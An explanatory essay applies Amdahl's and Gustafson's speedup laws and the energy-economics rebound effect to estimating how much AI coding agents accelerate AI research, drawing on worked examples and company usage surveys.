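# Gustafson's law and rebound effects: when faster tools enlarge the research workload

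## Finishing sooner or doing more: two ways to measure a speedup

Amdahl's law and Gustafson's law are formulas for the speedup of a job when only part of it goes faster. Speedup is the time the job takes without the improvement divided by the time it takes with it. Amdahl's law (1967) applies to a job of fixed size, while Gustafson's law (1988) applies to a job that grows to fill the time available. Engineers developed both for parallel computers, which divide one program among many processors, but the arithmetic also applies to other kinds of work.

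AI tools now write much of the code needed for experiments in AI research. A researcher whose code arrives sooner can either finish the planned experiments early or work the same hours and run more experiments. Economists saw a similar choice long ago in the use of coal, and they call the second outcome the rebound effect. Amdahl's law measures the time saved on a fixed workload, while Gustafson's law measures the extra work done in the same time. The two can give quite different speedups for the same tool, so anyone who estimates how much AI accelerates AI research has to decide which of these to measure.

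### Experiments, sweeps and ablations

An experiment in AI research usually means training a model, or running an existing one, under controlled conditions and measuring how well it does. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide the research process into four stages: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Design includes writing and debugging the code, which is the main work of coding agents, programs that do this with limited supervision. Running an experiment can be as simple as starting the code, though large training runs spread over many machines need monitoring. In analysis, AI systems already draw charts and identify patterns across runs.

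The stages do not speed up evenly. Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for *Automation of AI R&D*, and all of them expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on coding and debugging. They thought interpreting results would be harder to automate, because it takes deep reasoning about unfamiliar situations and mistakes have serious consequences. Those interviews are more than two years old, and the tools have improved a great deal since. The unevenness matters here because both laws describe what happens when some of the work speeds up more than the rest.

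Much of the work consists of very similar training runs. A sweep is a set of runs that differ only in chosen settings, such as the learning rate (how large a correction the model makes at each training step) or the batch size (how much data it processes before each correction). *Predictable Scale* (2025) trained 120 language models from scratch with different combinations of those two settings to find which worked best.

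*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) used a simple rule to decide how large a sweep should be. The sweep covered learning rates spaced by a factor of √2 and batch sizes spaced by a factor of two, and whenever the best result fell on the edge of the grid, the grid was widened until it fell inside. The training method also had a second learning rate, which was tried at five values. Each additional setting multiplies the number of runs, so a grid of 20 becomes a grid of 100 if every point has to be tried at five values of another setting.

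An ablation is a run with one component of a method removed or changed, to see what that component contributes. In *AblationBench*, Abramovich and Chechik (2025) collected ablations from published machine-learning papers and found about four per paper on average. Of these, 59 percent modified a component and 41 percent removed one. Reviewers keep asking for more. Nearly half of the papers submitted from 2023 to 2025 to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, drew at least one review that mentioned ablations. There is almost always another setting to try or component to remove, so the amount of experimental work in a project is not fixed.

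### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, then a computer architect at IBM, argued against machines with many processors. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40 percent of the instructions in production runs went on housekeeping, which meant managing and moving data, and that this work appeared to be sequential, with one step having to wait for another. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve that share but was highly unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. He concluded that housekeeping alone would limit any parallel machine to between five and seven times the speed of a sequential one.

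The paper contains no equations. The formula that now bears Amdahl's name is easy to derive, and the notation here is that of Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*. Suppose a job takes one unit of time on a single processor. Let s be the share of that time spent on serial work, which a machine must do in sequence, and let p be the share spent on work that several processors can divide among themselves, so that s + p = 1. Now give the job N processors. The serial work still takes s. The rest shrinks to p/N. The whole job therefore takes s + p/N, and

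Speedup = 1 / (s + p/N).

As N grows, p/N shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches its upper limit, 1/s. One hour of serial work in a 100-hour job caps the speedup at 100, however many processors are used. If housekeeping takes 20 percent of the job, half of Amdahl's 40 percent, the cap is five.

For a coding tool, p is the share of working time that the tool speeds up, N is the factor by which it speeds up that share, and s is the remaining share. The formula then gives the *fixed-work speedup*, which is how many times faster a set amount of work gets finished.

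### Gustafson's law and the Sandia machine

Two decades later, John Gustafson was working at Sandia National Laboratories on a computer with 1,024 processors. He reported results for three engineering programs, which calculated the stress in a beam, the motion of surface waves and an unstable flow of fluid. Serial work took between 0.4 and 0.8 percent of the time. With those shares, Amdahl's formula predicts that the machine would run about 110 to 200 times faster than one processor, but Gustafson reported speedups of 1,021, 1,020 and 1,016.

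Gustafson argued that, outside academic research, hardly anybody runs a problem of fixed size on more and more processors. When engineers get a bigger computer, they refine the grid or add time steps until the job again takes about as long as they are prepared to wait. *Compilers and More* (Wolfe, 2015) gives the example of weather forecasting. The daily forecast has to finish in two to four hours, and forecasters use a faster computer to make it more precise rather than to finish it sooner.

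So Gustafson turned the question round. Take the enlarged job as it runs on the parallel machine, and ask how long a single processor would have needed for it. Let s' be the share of the parallel machine's running time that goes on serial work and p' the share that goes on parallel work, with s' + p' = 1. A single processor would need s' for the serial work, as before, but N times p' for the rest. Hence

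Scaled speedup = s' + p'N.

Gustafson credited the formula to a Sandia colleague, E. Barsis. It gives the *scaled speedup*, which is how many times as long the enlarged workload would have taken without the improvement. When s' is 0.004 and N is 1,024, the scaled speedup is 1,020.

Scaled speedup assumes that the serial part of a program does not grow with the problem, which Gustafson called a first approximation. Loading and starting the program take about as long for a large simulation as for a small one. The assumption held very well at Sandia. When the team scaled the problems up for 1,024 processors, the parallel work grew by a factor of 1,023.99 or slightly more in all three programs. Wolfe gives the example of a program that is 90 percent parallel, which can never run more than 10 times faster under Amdahl's law. If the problem is made a thousand times larger and run on 1,000 processors,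 the scaled speedup is about 900, but only if the serial part stays the same size.

In *Development of Parallel Methods for a 1024-Processor Hypercube*, Gustafson, Montry and Benner (1988) measured speedup both ways on the same computer with the same three applications. They found speedups of 502 to 637 with the problem size fixed, and 1,009 to 1,020 with the size scaled up to suit the machine.

The paper also shows that a scaled speedup can depend on a hypothetical single-processor run. One of the enlarged wave simulations needed 340 megabytes for its data, but each processor had only half a megabyte of memory, so nobody could time the problem on one processor. The team instead estimated that time by measuring how long the processors spent communicating and waiting, which a lone processor would not have had to do, and subtracting it. In their illustration, 40 seconds of such overhead in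 a 10,000-second job makes the machine 99.6 percent efficient, which gives a speedup of about 1,020 on 1,024 processors. An AI researcher asked how long this month's experiments would have taken by hand has to make the same kind of estimate from much poorer measurements.

*Amdahl, Gustafson, coding agents, and you* (2026), a post on the software-engineering blog Surfing Complexity, predicts that programmers with AI tools will behave as Gustafson's engineers did and take on more work. It draws on the "law of stretched systems", a maxim from the study of complex workplaces, which holds that people always end up driving a system to its full capacity. The post adds that the human effort of coordinating all the agents limits this process.

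### One week, three answers

A small example shows how far apart the two measures can be. A researcher works 40 hours a week and runs 10 experiments. Each takes 3 hours of coding and 1 hour of reading the results, which makes 30 hours of coding and 10 of reading. Then a tool makes the coding five times faster, so that an experiment needs 36 minutes of it. The reading goes no faster than before. (The example ignores the chip time that the runs themselves need, as if the laboratory had plenty.)

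If the researcher does the same 10 experiments and stops, the work takes 6 hours of coding and 10 of reading. That is 16 hours instead of 40, a speedup of 2.5. Amdahl's formula gives the same figure. Reading took a quarter of the original week (s = 0.25), coding took the rest (p = 0.75), and coding is now five times faster (N = 5), so the speedup is 1/(0.25 + 0.75/5) = 2.5.

Now suppose the researcher fills the week with more experiments. If the researcher still spends an hour of reading on each one, an experiment takes 1.6 hours and 25 fit in the week. Without the tool, those 25 would have taken 100 hours, so the speedup is still 2.5 even though the researcher has done more work.

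Under Gustafson's condition, the reading takes 10 hours in total, however many experiments there are. That leaves 30 hours of the 40-hour week for coding, enough for 50 experiments. Coding 50 experiments by hand would have taken 150 hours, so the week's work, including the reading, would have taken 160 hours instead of 40. The scaled speedup is 4.0, and Gustafson's formula gives the same result: 0.25 + 0.75 × 5 = 4.0.

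| How the researcher spends the week | Experiments | Coding | Reading | Total | Same work without the tool | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 10 | 30 h | 10 h | 40 h | 40 h | 1.0 |
| Same 10 experiments, then stop | 10 | 6 h | 10 h | 16 h | 40 h | 2.5 |
| Full week, an hour of reading for each | 25 | 15 h | 25 h | 40 h | 100 h | 2.5 |
| Full week, 10 hours of reading in total | 50 | 30 h | 10 h | 40 h | 160 h | 4.0 |

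The speedups of 2.5 and 4.0 differ only because they assume different reading times. In the last row, the researcher spends 12 minutes reading the results of each experiment, down from an hour. If r is the hours spent reading per experiment, the speedup for a full week is (3 + r)/(0.6 + r), which is 2.5 when r is one hour and 4.0 when r is 12 minutes. The speedup rises as r falls, up to the tool's maximum of 5.0 when the researcher reads no results.

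The higher figure is reasonable for experiments that roughly meet Gustafson's condition. Fifty runs of a sweep over learning rates make one curve, and finding the lowest point on a curve with 50 points takes hardly longer than on a curve with 10. Interpreting ablations of 50 different components takes much longer than interpreting 10, because each result has to be understood separately and some will be puzzling. Chan and colleagues raise the possibility that, as AI does more of the research, human work will shift towards verifying that experiments were designed and run correctly. This checking grows with the number of experiments, and where people actually do it, the lower figure is the better guide.

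METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, makes a related distinction between *uplift on old tasks*, the time AI saves on what people did before they had it, and *uplift on new tasks*, the time it saves on what they choose to do once they have it.

### One identity, measured at two moments

Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, showed that the two laws are the same equation. Many people in parallel computing had thought for years that they contradicted each other, because the two laws measure the serial share of a job differently. Amdahl's s is the serial share of the time the job takes on one processor, before any speedup. Gustafson's s' is the serial share of the time it takes on many processors, after the speedup. Since the speedup shrinks the time spent on the rest of the work, the serial part makes up a larger fraction of what is left, so s' is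 larger than s for the same job, often much larger.

Shi's example uses 10 processors and a run in which serial work takes 60 percent of the elapsed time. With a serial share of 0.6, Gustafson's formula gives a speedup of 4.6 and Amdahl's gives 1.6. Using 0.6 in Amdahl's formula is a mistake, because that formula needs the serial share of the running time on one processor. If the run took 10 seconds, 6 of them serial, one processor would have needed 6 seconds for the serial part and 40 for the rest. The serial share is then 6/46, or about 0.13, and Amdahl's formula also gives 4.6.

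The conversion works for any job:

s = s' / (s' + p'N).

The serial fractions of 0.4 to 0.8 percent that Gustafson reported for the Sandia programs were shares of the parallel machine's time. Shi calculated that the same work would take 0.0004 to 0.0008 percent of a single processor's time. With those figures, Amdahl's formula gives speedups of 1,016 to 1,020, so the Sandia results are consistent with Amdahl's law.

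The researcher's week works the same way. In the week with 50 experiments, reading takes 10 of the 40 hours, so s' is 0.25. That week's work would have taken 160 hours by hand, so s is 10/160, or 0.0625, and Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of 4.0. In the week with 25 experiments, reading takes 25 of the 40 hours, so s' is 0.625 and Gustafson's formula gives 0.625 + 0.375 × 5 = 2.5. Either law gives either answer with the right share. Using 0.25 produced two speedups only because it described the old week in one calculation and the new week in the other.

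Shi's algebra is correct, so both formulas give the same speedup for any one workload, but it doesn't help in choosing the workload. Sandia's speedups of 502 to 637 and 1,009 to 1,020 are both correct for the same machine, and they differ because the jobs were of different sizes. Shi advised dropping percentages and comparing times directly. For AI research, that would mean reporting the hours spent coding and reading, and for which experiments, before combining them into a single multiple.

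### Where the saved hours go

Economists came to the enlarged workload from the other side. They began with the saving that a more efficient technology promises and asked how much of it ever arrives. The *rebound effect* is the part of an expected saving that gets used up because people do more of whatever has become cheaper. Sorrell (2007), in *The Rebound Effect*, a review of more than 500 studies and reports on energy efficiency, gives the standard example of drivers who buy a fuel-efficient car and then drive further, since each mile costs less. As a formula,

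Rebound = 1 − (actual saving / expected saving).

With a rebound of 20 percent, people get 80 percent of the saving they expected. At 100 percent they get none of it.

Rebound can also exceed 100 percent, so that total use rises. The economist William Stanley Jevons described this outcome in *The Coal Question* in 1865, and it is now called the Jevons paradox, or backfire among energy economists. Jevons argued that steam engines that burned less coal for the same power would not conserve England's coal, because people would find so many more uses for steam. The writer Cal Newport notes that coal consumption did rise, and that the paradox is popular again in arguments about AI and jobs. If one programmer can do the work of five, companies might dismiss four programmers, or cheap software might attract so many new buyers that they keep all five.

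Backfire is unusual. For home heating, cooling and driving in rich countries, Sorrell put the direct rebound at probably under 30 percent, and expected it to fall as people come to want no more warmth or travel. Sorrell found backfire more plausible for general-purpose technologies that producers adopt at an early stage, such as the steam engine, than for something like loft insulation. A coding tool in a research laboratory looks more like the steam engine, if only because demand for experiments shows little sign of running out.

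The tool cuts the researcher's 40 hours of weekly work to 16, so the expected saving is 24 hours. If the researcher works 28 hours, the actual saving is 12 hours and the rebound is 50 percent. If the week stays at 40 hours, the actual saving is zero and the rebound is 100 percent. If faster experiments lead the researcher to work 44 hours, the actual saving is minus 4 hours and the rebound is 1 + 4/24, or about 117 percent, which is a small-scale example of the Jevons paradox.

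For someone on a fixed salary and fixed hours, then, the rebound in total hours is 100 percent almost by definition. Splitting the hours by task is more informative. Sorrell warns that estimates of rebound depend on what one measures and at what level, and they do here. The tool should save 24 hours, all of them coding. In the week with 25 experiments, coding takes 15 hours instead of 30, so 15 of the 24 hours go to reading results. The other 9 go back into coding, a rebound in coding time of 37.5 percent. In the week with 50 experiments, the researcher codes for 30 hours, as before, so the rebound in coding time is 100 percent.

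The calculation can show where the time went but not whether it was well spent, because it counts only hours. When a driver burns the petrol that a better engine should have saved, an energy planner can reasonably count that as a loss, since the aim was to save petrol. But a laboratory that buys a coding tool may never have wanted shorter weeks. For such a laboratory, a rebound of 100 percent could mean that the tool did what the laboratory bought it to do, or that a good researcher spent the week on 50 experiments when 10 would have been enough.

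## What researchers do with the time that AI tools save

A researcher who can now finish a week's work in 16 hours can stop early or fill the remaining time with more work. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how their own staff use AI, and at both companies people have mostly taken on more work. Some of it is more runs of a familiar kind, such as bigger sweeps, extra ablations and repeats. Some is projects that used to be too large or tedious to start. The rest is side work, such as dashboards and small repairs.

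### Extra runs, revived projects and side work

Extra runs are the easiest work to add, because a researcher who has the code for one run often needs only small changes for the next. Anthropic (2025) sorted records of how its teams used Claude Code, its coding agent. The pretraining team, which helps train Claude models, used the agent mostly to build new features (54.6 percent of its use), and much of that was running extra experiments. A researcher at the company ran many copies of Claude at once, each trying a different approach to one problem. The researcher said that a very capable model was more like having a million horses than the faster car people imagine. The faster car illustrates Amdahl's law, and the million horses illustrate Gustafson's if there are enough tasks for all of them.

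A revived project can be a single neglected paper. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) describes how Andrew Hall, a Stanford business school professor, updated a study of universal voting by mail that he had published five years earlier. Hall thought that researchers should update papers like this, "but no one ever does that". Claude Code gathered new data, ran the analyses and drafted a new paper with little prompting. Hall then hired a graduate student to audit the result by hand, which revealed a number of errors, including missing data. The agent did a job that nobody had been doing, but it also created a new job, the audit, which a person did at the usual human speed.

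The Decoder, a technology news site, describes eight larger projects in which coding agents modernised or rewrote scientific software. In one, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex took turns as developer and reviewer while moving about 10,000 lines of an immunology program from one machine-learning framework to another. A more ambitious project rebuilt STAR, a program that matches genetic sequences to a genome.

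Side work includes fixing what Anthropic's staff call "papercuts", small annoyances that people normally leave alone. These fixes made up 8.6 percent of Claude Code tasks and ranged from shortcuts for typing commands to tools for charting a program's performance. Some side work takes people outside their own job. One Anthropic engineer who normally worked on the parts of software that users never see built a complex user interface. OpenAI found that engineering or coding made up more than a quarter of what its business staff did with Codex.

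Some jobs are hard to classify. The interactive dashboard, which also appears in METR's survey of technical workers, is the stock example of side work. But in the 40-hour example, a dashboard that cut the time spent reading each result from an hour to 12 minutes would let the researcher run 50 experiments a week instead of 25.

### What Anthropic's staff reported

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they used Claude in 59 percent of their daily work, up from the 28 percent they recalled for a year earlier. They estimated their productivity gain at 50 percent, up from 20 percent.

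The survey also asked about 11 types of work, such as debugging, testing and writing documentation. For each, respondents rated how Claude affected the time they spent and the volume they produced, on a five-point scale from "significant decrease" to "significant increase". For almost every type of work, they reported spending slightly less time and producing considerably more.

That pattern implies a large rebound within each type of work. For example, most of the time that Claude could have saved on debugging went into more debugging. Not all of this extra work was voluntary. Some people spent significantly more time on tasks when they used Claude, which the averages don't show. They generally said they had to clean up its code or work to understand code they had not written. Others said they tested more thoroughly or persisted with problems they would once have dropped.

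The five-step scale cannot show how many times output multiplied, since nobody knows how much more output a "significant increase" is. One of the examples of output volume in the questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, was plots made "per unit of time". Someone who took that literally would report a big increase after making the same plots in half the time. This matters less because time spent fell only slightly. If people work at a much higher rate for nearly as long, they produce more in total.

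The way the survey was conducted gives better reasons for caution. About half of the respondents answered a general post on the company's internal chat, and the rest were the 31 percent who replied to direct messages, so enthusiasts may be over-represented. The first question asked for the respondent's name, and the employer sells the product. Anthropic acknowledges that people may have inflated their answers. It also measured a 67 percent rise in merged pull requests (packaged changes accepted into the shared code) per engineer per day when its engineers adopted Claude Code. The increase in activity is therefore unlikely to be imaginary, although smaller pull requests would also raise the number.

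### How much of the work was new

Anthropic's best-known figure is that 27 percent of Claude-assisted work would not have been done otherwise. The survey asked people to estimate the share of such work and defined it strictly: "no one would have done it if Claude hadn't". This excludes an ablation that the researcher would have run next month or that a colleague would have run.

People chose one of five bands (0–20, 20–40, 40–60, 60–80 or 80–100 percent), with no separate option for zero, so the answers were much coarser than the result. Calculating an average from bands means assigning a number to each, usually the midpoint. A person who had done no new work would then count as 10 percent, and an average of 27 percent could stand for a true figure anywhere from 17 to 37 percent, depending on where people belonged within their bands.

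The 27 percent is a share of the work that involved Claude, which was 59 percent of all work. New work therefore made up roughly 16 percent of everything these employees did, assuming its share was similar for heavy and light users.

The staff reported a productivity gain of 50 percent, so suppose that they used to do 100 units of work in a given period and now do 150. If 16 percent of the 150 is work that nobody would otherwise have done, that makes 24 new units. The remaining 126 consist of the original 100 and another 26 that somebody would have done eventually. So about half of the extra output was new work, and the other half was work done sooner than it would have been. These are rough numbers based on self-reports, but they suggest that even in 2025 the tools led to a good deal of both.

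Another difficulty is that respondents had to decide for themselves whether "work" meant hours, tasks or output. Suppose a researcher uses Claude to build a dashboard in an afternoon, and it would have taken three weeks by hand. The dashboard accounts for a small share of the hours the researcher works that month, but a very large share of the hours the same month's work would have taken without AI. Shi found the same problem in the serial shares of the two laws.

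The 27 percent figure also does not separate useful new experiments from other added work. People's examples included scaling up projects, documentation and testing, dashboards, and exploratory work that was not worth doing by hand. The 8.6 percent for papercuts cannot simply be subtracted from the 27 percent, because it is a share of Claude Code tasks and some of those fixes would have happened anyway.

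### Working hours

It is harder to establish whether anyone worked shorter hours, because none of the 24 questions in the Anthropic questionnaire is about working hours. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the saved time went into more engineering, other kinds of task, dealing with Claude and reviewing its output, or life outside work.

Of these, doing more tasks has the most support, since output rose in every type of work. The interviews suggest one reason. Several people said that starting a job took less effort than before, and one was now "willing to tackle so many additional things". If a tool makes people less reluctant to start tasks, they will start more of them, whether or not each one takes less time.

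Reviewing took some of the time as well. One employee estimated that at least 70 percent of the job had shifted towards reviewing and revising code rather than writing it. More than half of the engineers said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. Those answers date from the summer of 2025, when Claude Opus 4 was among the company's strongest models. Agents have since become much more capable, but they still need attention. At OpenAI, people intervened at least once in over half of the tasks that agents completed successfully in the six months to July 2026, among those that would take a person four to eight hours.

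OpenAI's researchers have clearly saved time on both asking for help and giving it. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance decline in 2026. One team stopped holding the sessions and spent the time improving its systems instead. Posts to one of the main internal support channels also fell, apparently without moving to another channel. None of this evidence shows whether individual researchers now work shorter or longer hours.

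### Agent runtime and spending at OpenAI

In its September account of these changes, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI also measured how much its research organisation used agents, converting the hours they ran into eight-hour workdays. Before June 2026, the total was still below that of human labour. By mid-August there were 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. A November sequel, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), put the average at 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The two ratios are only roughly comparable, because the first divides by human workdays and the second by people. OpenAI also uses "researcher" for anyone in the research organisation, including those who manage projects or build infrastructure.

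The numbers can climb so fast because agents run in parallel. In the November report, more than two-thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least four simultaneous agents. The September figures for these peaks included subagents, which agents launch themselves to handle parts of a job, so a peak of four did not require four separate requests from a person. Running several agents was already common across the company by June. Vaughan (2026), summarising data on Codex use, reports that 28.6 percent of OpenAI's workers ran five or more at once in the week ending 11 June, while only 10.7 percent ran one at a time. At the 99th percentile, a worker's agents ran for a total of 71 hours a day, equivalent to about three agents running nonstop.

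*OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the 3.1 figure measures how long agents run and does not imply a speedup of about three. A researcher works for eight hours while four agents run for a combined total of about 25 hours. That total is the same whether the agents complete five useful implementations of experiments, complete three and reach two dead ends, or spend much of the time retrying things that failed.

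Runtime can also mislead in the other direction. An agent that does a day's human work in 20 minutes adds only 20 minutes to the total, while one that watches a training run overnight adds a full workday or more. Calculating a speedup requires knowing how long a person would have taken, which can't be worked out from runtime. Failure is also still common. The Rundown AI reports that in October agents completed, without anyone stepping in, 46 percent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The other 54 percent also count towards runtime. Part of the improvement may have come from researchers learning what to delegate, because the mix of tasks changed over those months.

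OpenAI also valued its agent use at API prices, the prices outside customers pay. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 worth of agents a day, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 worth. By October the median had reached $2,400. This fits a trend that the research group Epoch AI had noticed. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson estimated the recent doubling time by fitting the data with trend lines whose slope can change at a breakpoint.

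Between August and October, median spending rose about fourfold, while average runtime less than doubled. The typical researcher may have been catching up with the heaviest users, which would raise the median more than the average. An hour of agent time may also have become more expensive, for example because researchers switched to pricier models. In either case, a monthly doubling of spending does not mean that researchers' agents worked twice as long each month, let alone produced twice as much research.

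The kind of work the agents do has also changed. OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. In January, most of the text was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction, so the agents were mainly adding to the work that comes after someone has chosen an experiment.

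### Counting experiments and code

The number of experiments is the measurement closest to Gustafson's enlarged workload. OpenAI found that experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026, alongside greater use of Codex, and in August reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025. Counting experiments per person removes the effect of hiring but not the effect of more compute, which OpenAI notes also grew significantly after 2025. A researcher with twice the compute can run twice as many experiments of the same size without any AI tool.

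August, when the record was set, was also an unusual month. On 7 August, OpenAI placed extra security restrictions on work with Astra, its most capable model. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in a set of reinforcement-learning workloads (training by trial and reward) fell by 59.2 percent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop. Researchers had put most of the freed chips to other uses, much as Gustafson's engineers would have. If the substitute runs were smaller, the same chips would have produced more experiments, and the count would have risen without anyone working faster. This is a guess, but the count alone cannot rule it out.

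Code is even easier to count. OpenAI's researchers are contributing code faster, and METR cites Anthropic's report that its Mythos model increased merged lines of code eightfold, but adds that code production is hard to translate into research productivity. Merged lines would also increase eightfold if an agent wrote 800 lines where a careful programmer would have written 100.

Epoch AI tried to avoid this problem by estimating effort instead of length. It had language models judge how long each merged pull request from 41 core contributors to Codex's public code would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8 percent of contributor-days were estimated at more than 24 hours of work, up from 2 percent a year earlier.

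The Sandia team could base its single-processor times on measurements, but Epoch AI relies on language models to estimate how long the work would have taken by hand, and it calls their judgement imperfect. It treats the results as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. A contributor's output exceeded 24 hours of work by hand on only 8 percent of days.

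OpenAI expects that overall progress will probably not keep up with the growth in its counts of code and experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks. As agents take over some tasks, those hardest to automate take up more of researchers' effort. Amdahl made much the same point about housekeeping. The November report nevertheless lists lines of code and experiments under "outputs", beside an index of how capable the company's models are. Researchers do produce both, but an experiment is closer to an input to the research itself. Counting experiments also gives the fiftieth point on a learning-rate curve the same weight as the ablation that shows a method never worked.

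## The case that the larger workload is itself the gain

The case for the larger workload is that researchers ran too few experiments before AI tools arrived, because each one took too many hours, and that running more is the main benefit of the tools. This can be true even though experiments differ enormously in value.

Gustafson assumed that people running simulations enlarge the problem to fill the time they have, and this case assumes the same of researchers. A simulation's grid has no correct size, and the old one was coarse because the old computer was slow. Similarly, a researcher who ran 10 experiments in a 40-hour week did so because 10 would fit, not because the question needed 10. On this view the fixed-work speedup of 2.5 is accurate but irrelevant, since few researchers want to use faster tools just to finish the same 10 experiments in two days.

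A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly called two common measures relatively useless: how much AI speeds up a company's current work, and what fraction of the company's work AI does. The commenter objected that neither accounts for how AI changes which work the company does.

### Trying ideas instead of choosing among them

A researcher with five promising ideas and time for one has to pick. With a faster tool, the same researcher can try all five and keep whichever works.

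Something like this seems to have happened at Anthropic. A small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's research and interviewed roughly 15 employees for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. One researcher told the team that colleagues used to skip some experiments because coding a single idea could take up to two days. With AI assistance, they try far more ideas (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). This is one person's account, and it doesn't cover how many of those ideas succeed. Another interviewee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the company's speedup.

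If implementing an idea takes two days, or 16 hours, a fivefold speedup cuts that to 3.2 hours, so a researcher can try five ideas in the same two days. How much the researcher gains depends on how well people can pick the right idea in advance. Suppose exactly one of the five ideas works, and the researcher's first choice is right 40 percent of the time. Trying all five raises the chance of success from 40 to 100 percent, so five times as many experiments make success 2.5 times as likely. The increase would be fivefold if the researcher could only guess, and would shrink to nothing as the researcher's judgement approached perfect.

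There is some evidence that judgement is far from perfect. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores if they wished. The team kept only the comparisons that people felt strongly confident about, yet estimated that human researchers would agree with the resulting preferences just 77 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time, so leaving the choice to that model would not have helped. These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, and the proposals were all about safety, but when experts disagree this often about which of two ideas is better, trying both has an obvious appeal.

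### Repeating runs to see small effects

Two training runs with identical settings usually give slightly different results, because each starts from random numbers. A setting called the seed determines those numbers, and researchers repeat a run with several seeds to see how much of a result is luck. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of σ, the average of n runs has

Standard error = σ / √n.

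The standard error measures how far the average is likely to fall from the true value. Going from 5 seeds to 20 halves it, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of seeds.

Quadrupling the number of runs only halves the standard error, but that can determine whether researchers detect an improvement. Suppose scores vary from seed to seed with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and a new method adds 0.8 of a point. If a researcher runs the old and new methods with n seeds each, the standard error of the difference is σ√(2/n). With 5 seeds each, that is 0.63 points. The true effect is then 1.3 standard errors, and a researcher who applies the usual threshold of about two will miss it roughly three times in four. With 20 seeds each, the standard error is 0.32 points, the effect is 2.5 standard errors, and the chance of detecting it rises to about 72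 percent. Many of the improvements in a mature training method may be this small, and a laboratory can accumulate them only if it can detect them.

Repeats also nearly meet Gustafson's condition that the serial work should not grow, because twenty runs of one method still produce one average to read. But a coding tool helps less with repeats than with trying new ideas, since changing a seed takes one line of code. An agent can save some tedium by launching the runs, restarting those that crash and collecting the results, but the chip time still quadruples, so repeats depend more on spare chips than on fast coding.

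### Projects that used to take too long

Six months of engineering is about 26 weeks. A tool that makes the work five times faster cuts that to a little over five weeks. If the tool doesn't speed up a quarter of the work, the project takes 10.4 weeks, which is still a different kind of commitment from half a year.

A calculation of fixed-work speedup leaves this project out because nobody was doing it. A defender of the larger workload would say that this omission hides some of the tool's most valuable effects. Laboratories turn down six-month projects partly because of salaries, but also because the results can come too late. AI models go out of date quickly, so a careful study of one model's weaknesses may be worth a lot if it takes five weeks and almost nothing if it takes 26, because by then the model's successor is already in use. By shortening such a study, the tool creates value that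 the slower version would not have had.

The same reasoning applies to large rewrites of research software, or to a new system for generating training problems that would have tied up a team until the need for it had passed. This doesn't show that every revived project is a good one. Somebody once decided that each didn't justify six months of work, sometimes because the project had little value.

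### Searching more widely for rare successes

Some discoveries matter far more than others. If a few results account for most of a research programme's value, the ordinary experiment turns out to have almost no value, and the programme's success depends on the chance that its search includes one of those few results.

If one in a hundred of a laboratory's ideas is a major advance, ten independent trials have a 9.6 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of including at least one, and fifty have a 39.5 percent chance. Five times as many trials therefore give about four times the chance of success, which is much closer to proportional than the return on extra seeds. Returns stay nearly proportional while success remains unlikely, but they flatten once the laboratory has probably found what there was to find.

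This also answers Brinsa's objection that ten quick experiments can still yield nothing worth keeping. In the example, a set of ten yields nothing nine times out of ten, which is normal when successes are rare. A laboratory that judged its researchers by one week's results would abandon a search that succeeds over a year.

The calculation assumes that the fiftieth idea is as likely to succeed as the first, which may not be true. Researchers presumably used to try what they thought were their best ideas, so the ideas that AI adds are ones they ranked lower. The better they are at ranking ideas, the worse the odds of the added ones and the less the wider search gains. Baig and colleagues say that some proposals are often much more important or tractable than others, which is consistent with only a few results being valuable, but they give this as a reason to judge proposals carefully before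 starting.

### The slow corporation

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland use a thought experiment to consider what would happen to a laboratory that lost most of its labour. They imagine three companies with the same total chip time. NormalCorp resembles a future leading AI company, with 4,000 researchers and engineers and a year to work. SlowCorp has 800 people and a week to work, and none of its staff are better than the median at NormalCorp. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 world-class workers and 50 years.

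Most people would expect SlowCorp to do badly. Its staff could keep the chips busy, but they would have little time to think of good experiments or learn from one before starting the next. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of the time or less. If so, the argument runs, moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should speed up progress at least tenfold, and Greenblatt's best guess is 20 times. Anyone who accepts that losing labour would be crippling but doubts that adding it would help much has to explain why today's laboratories happen to be at the point where more labour stops helping.

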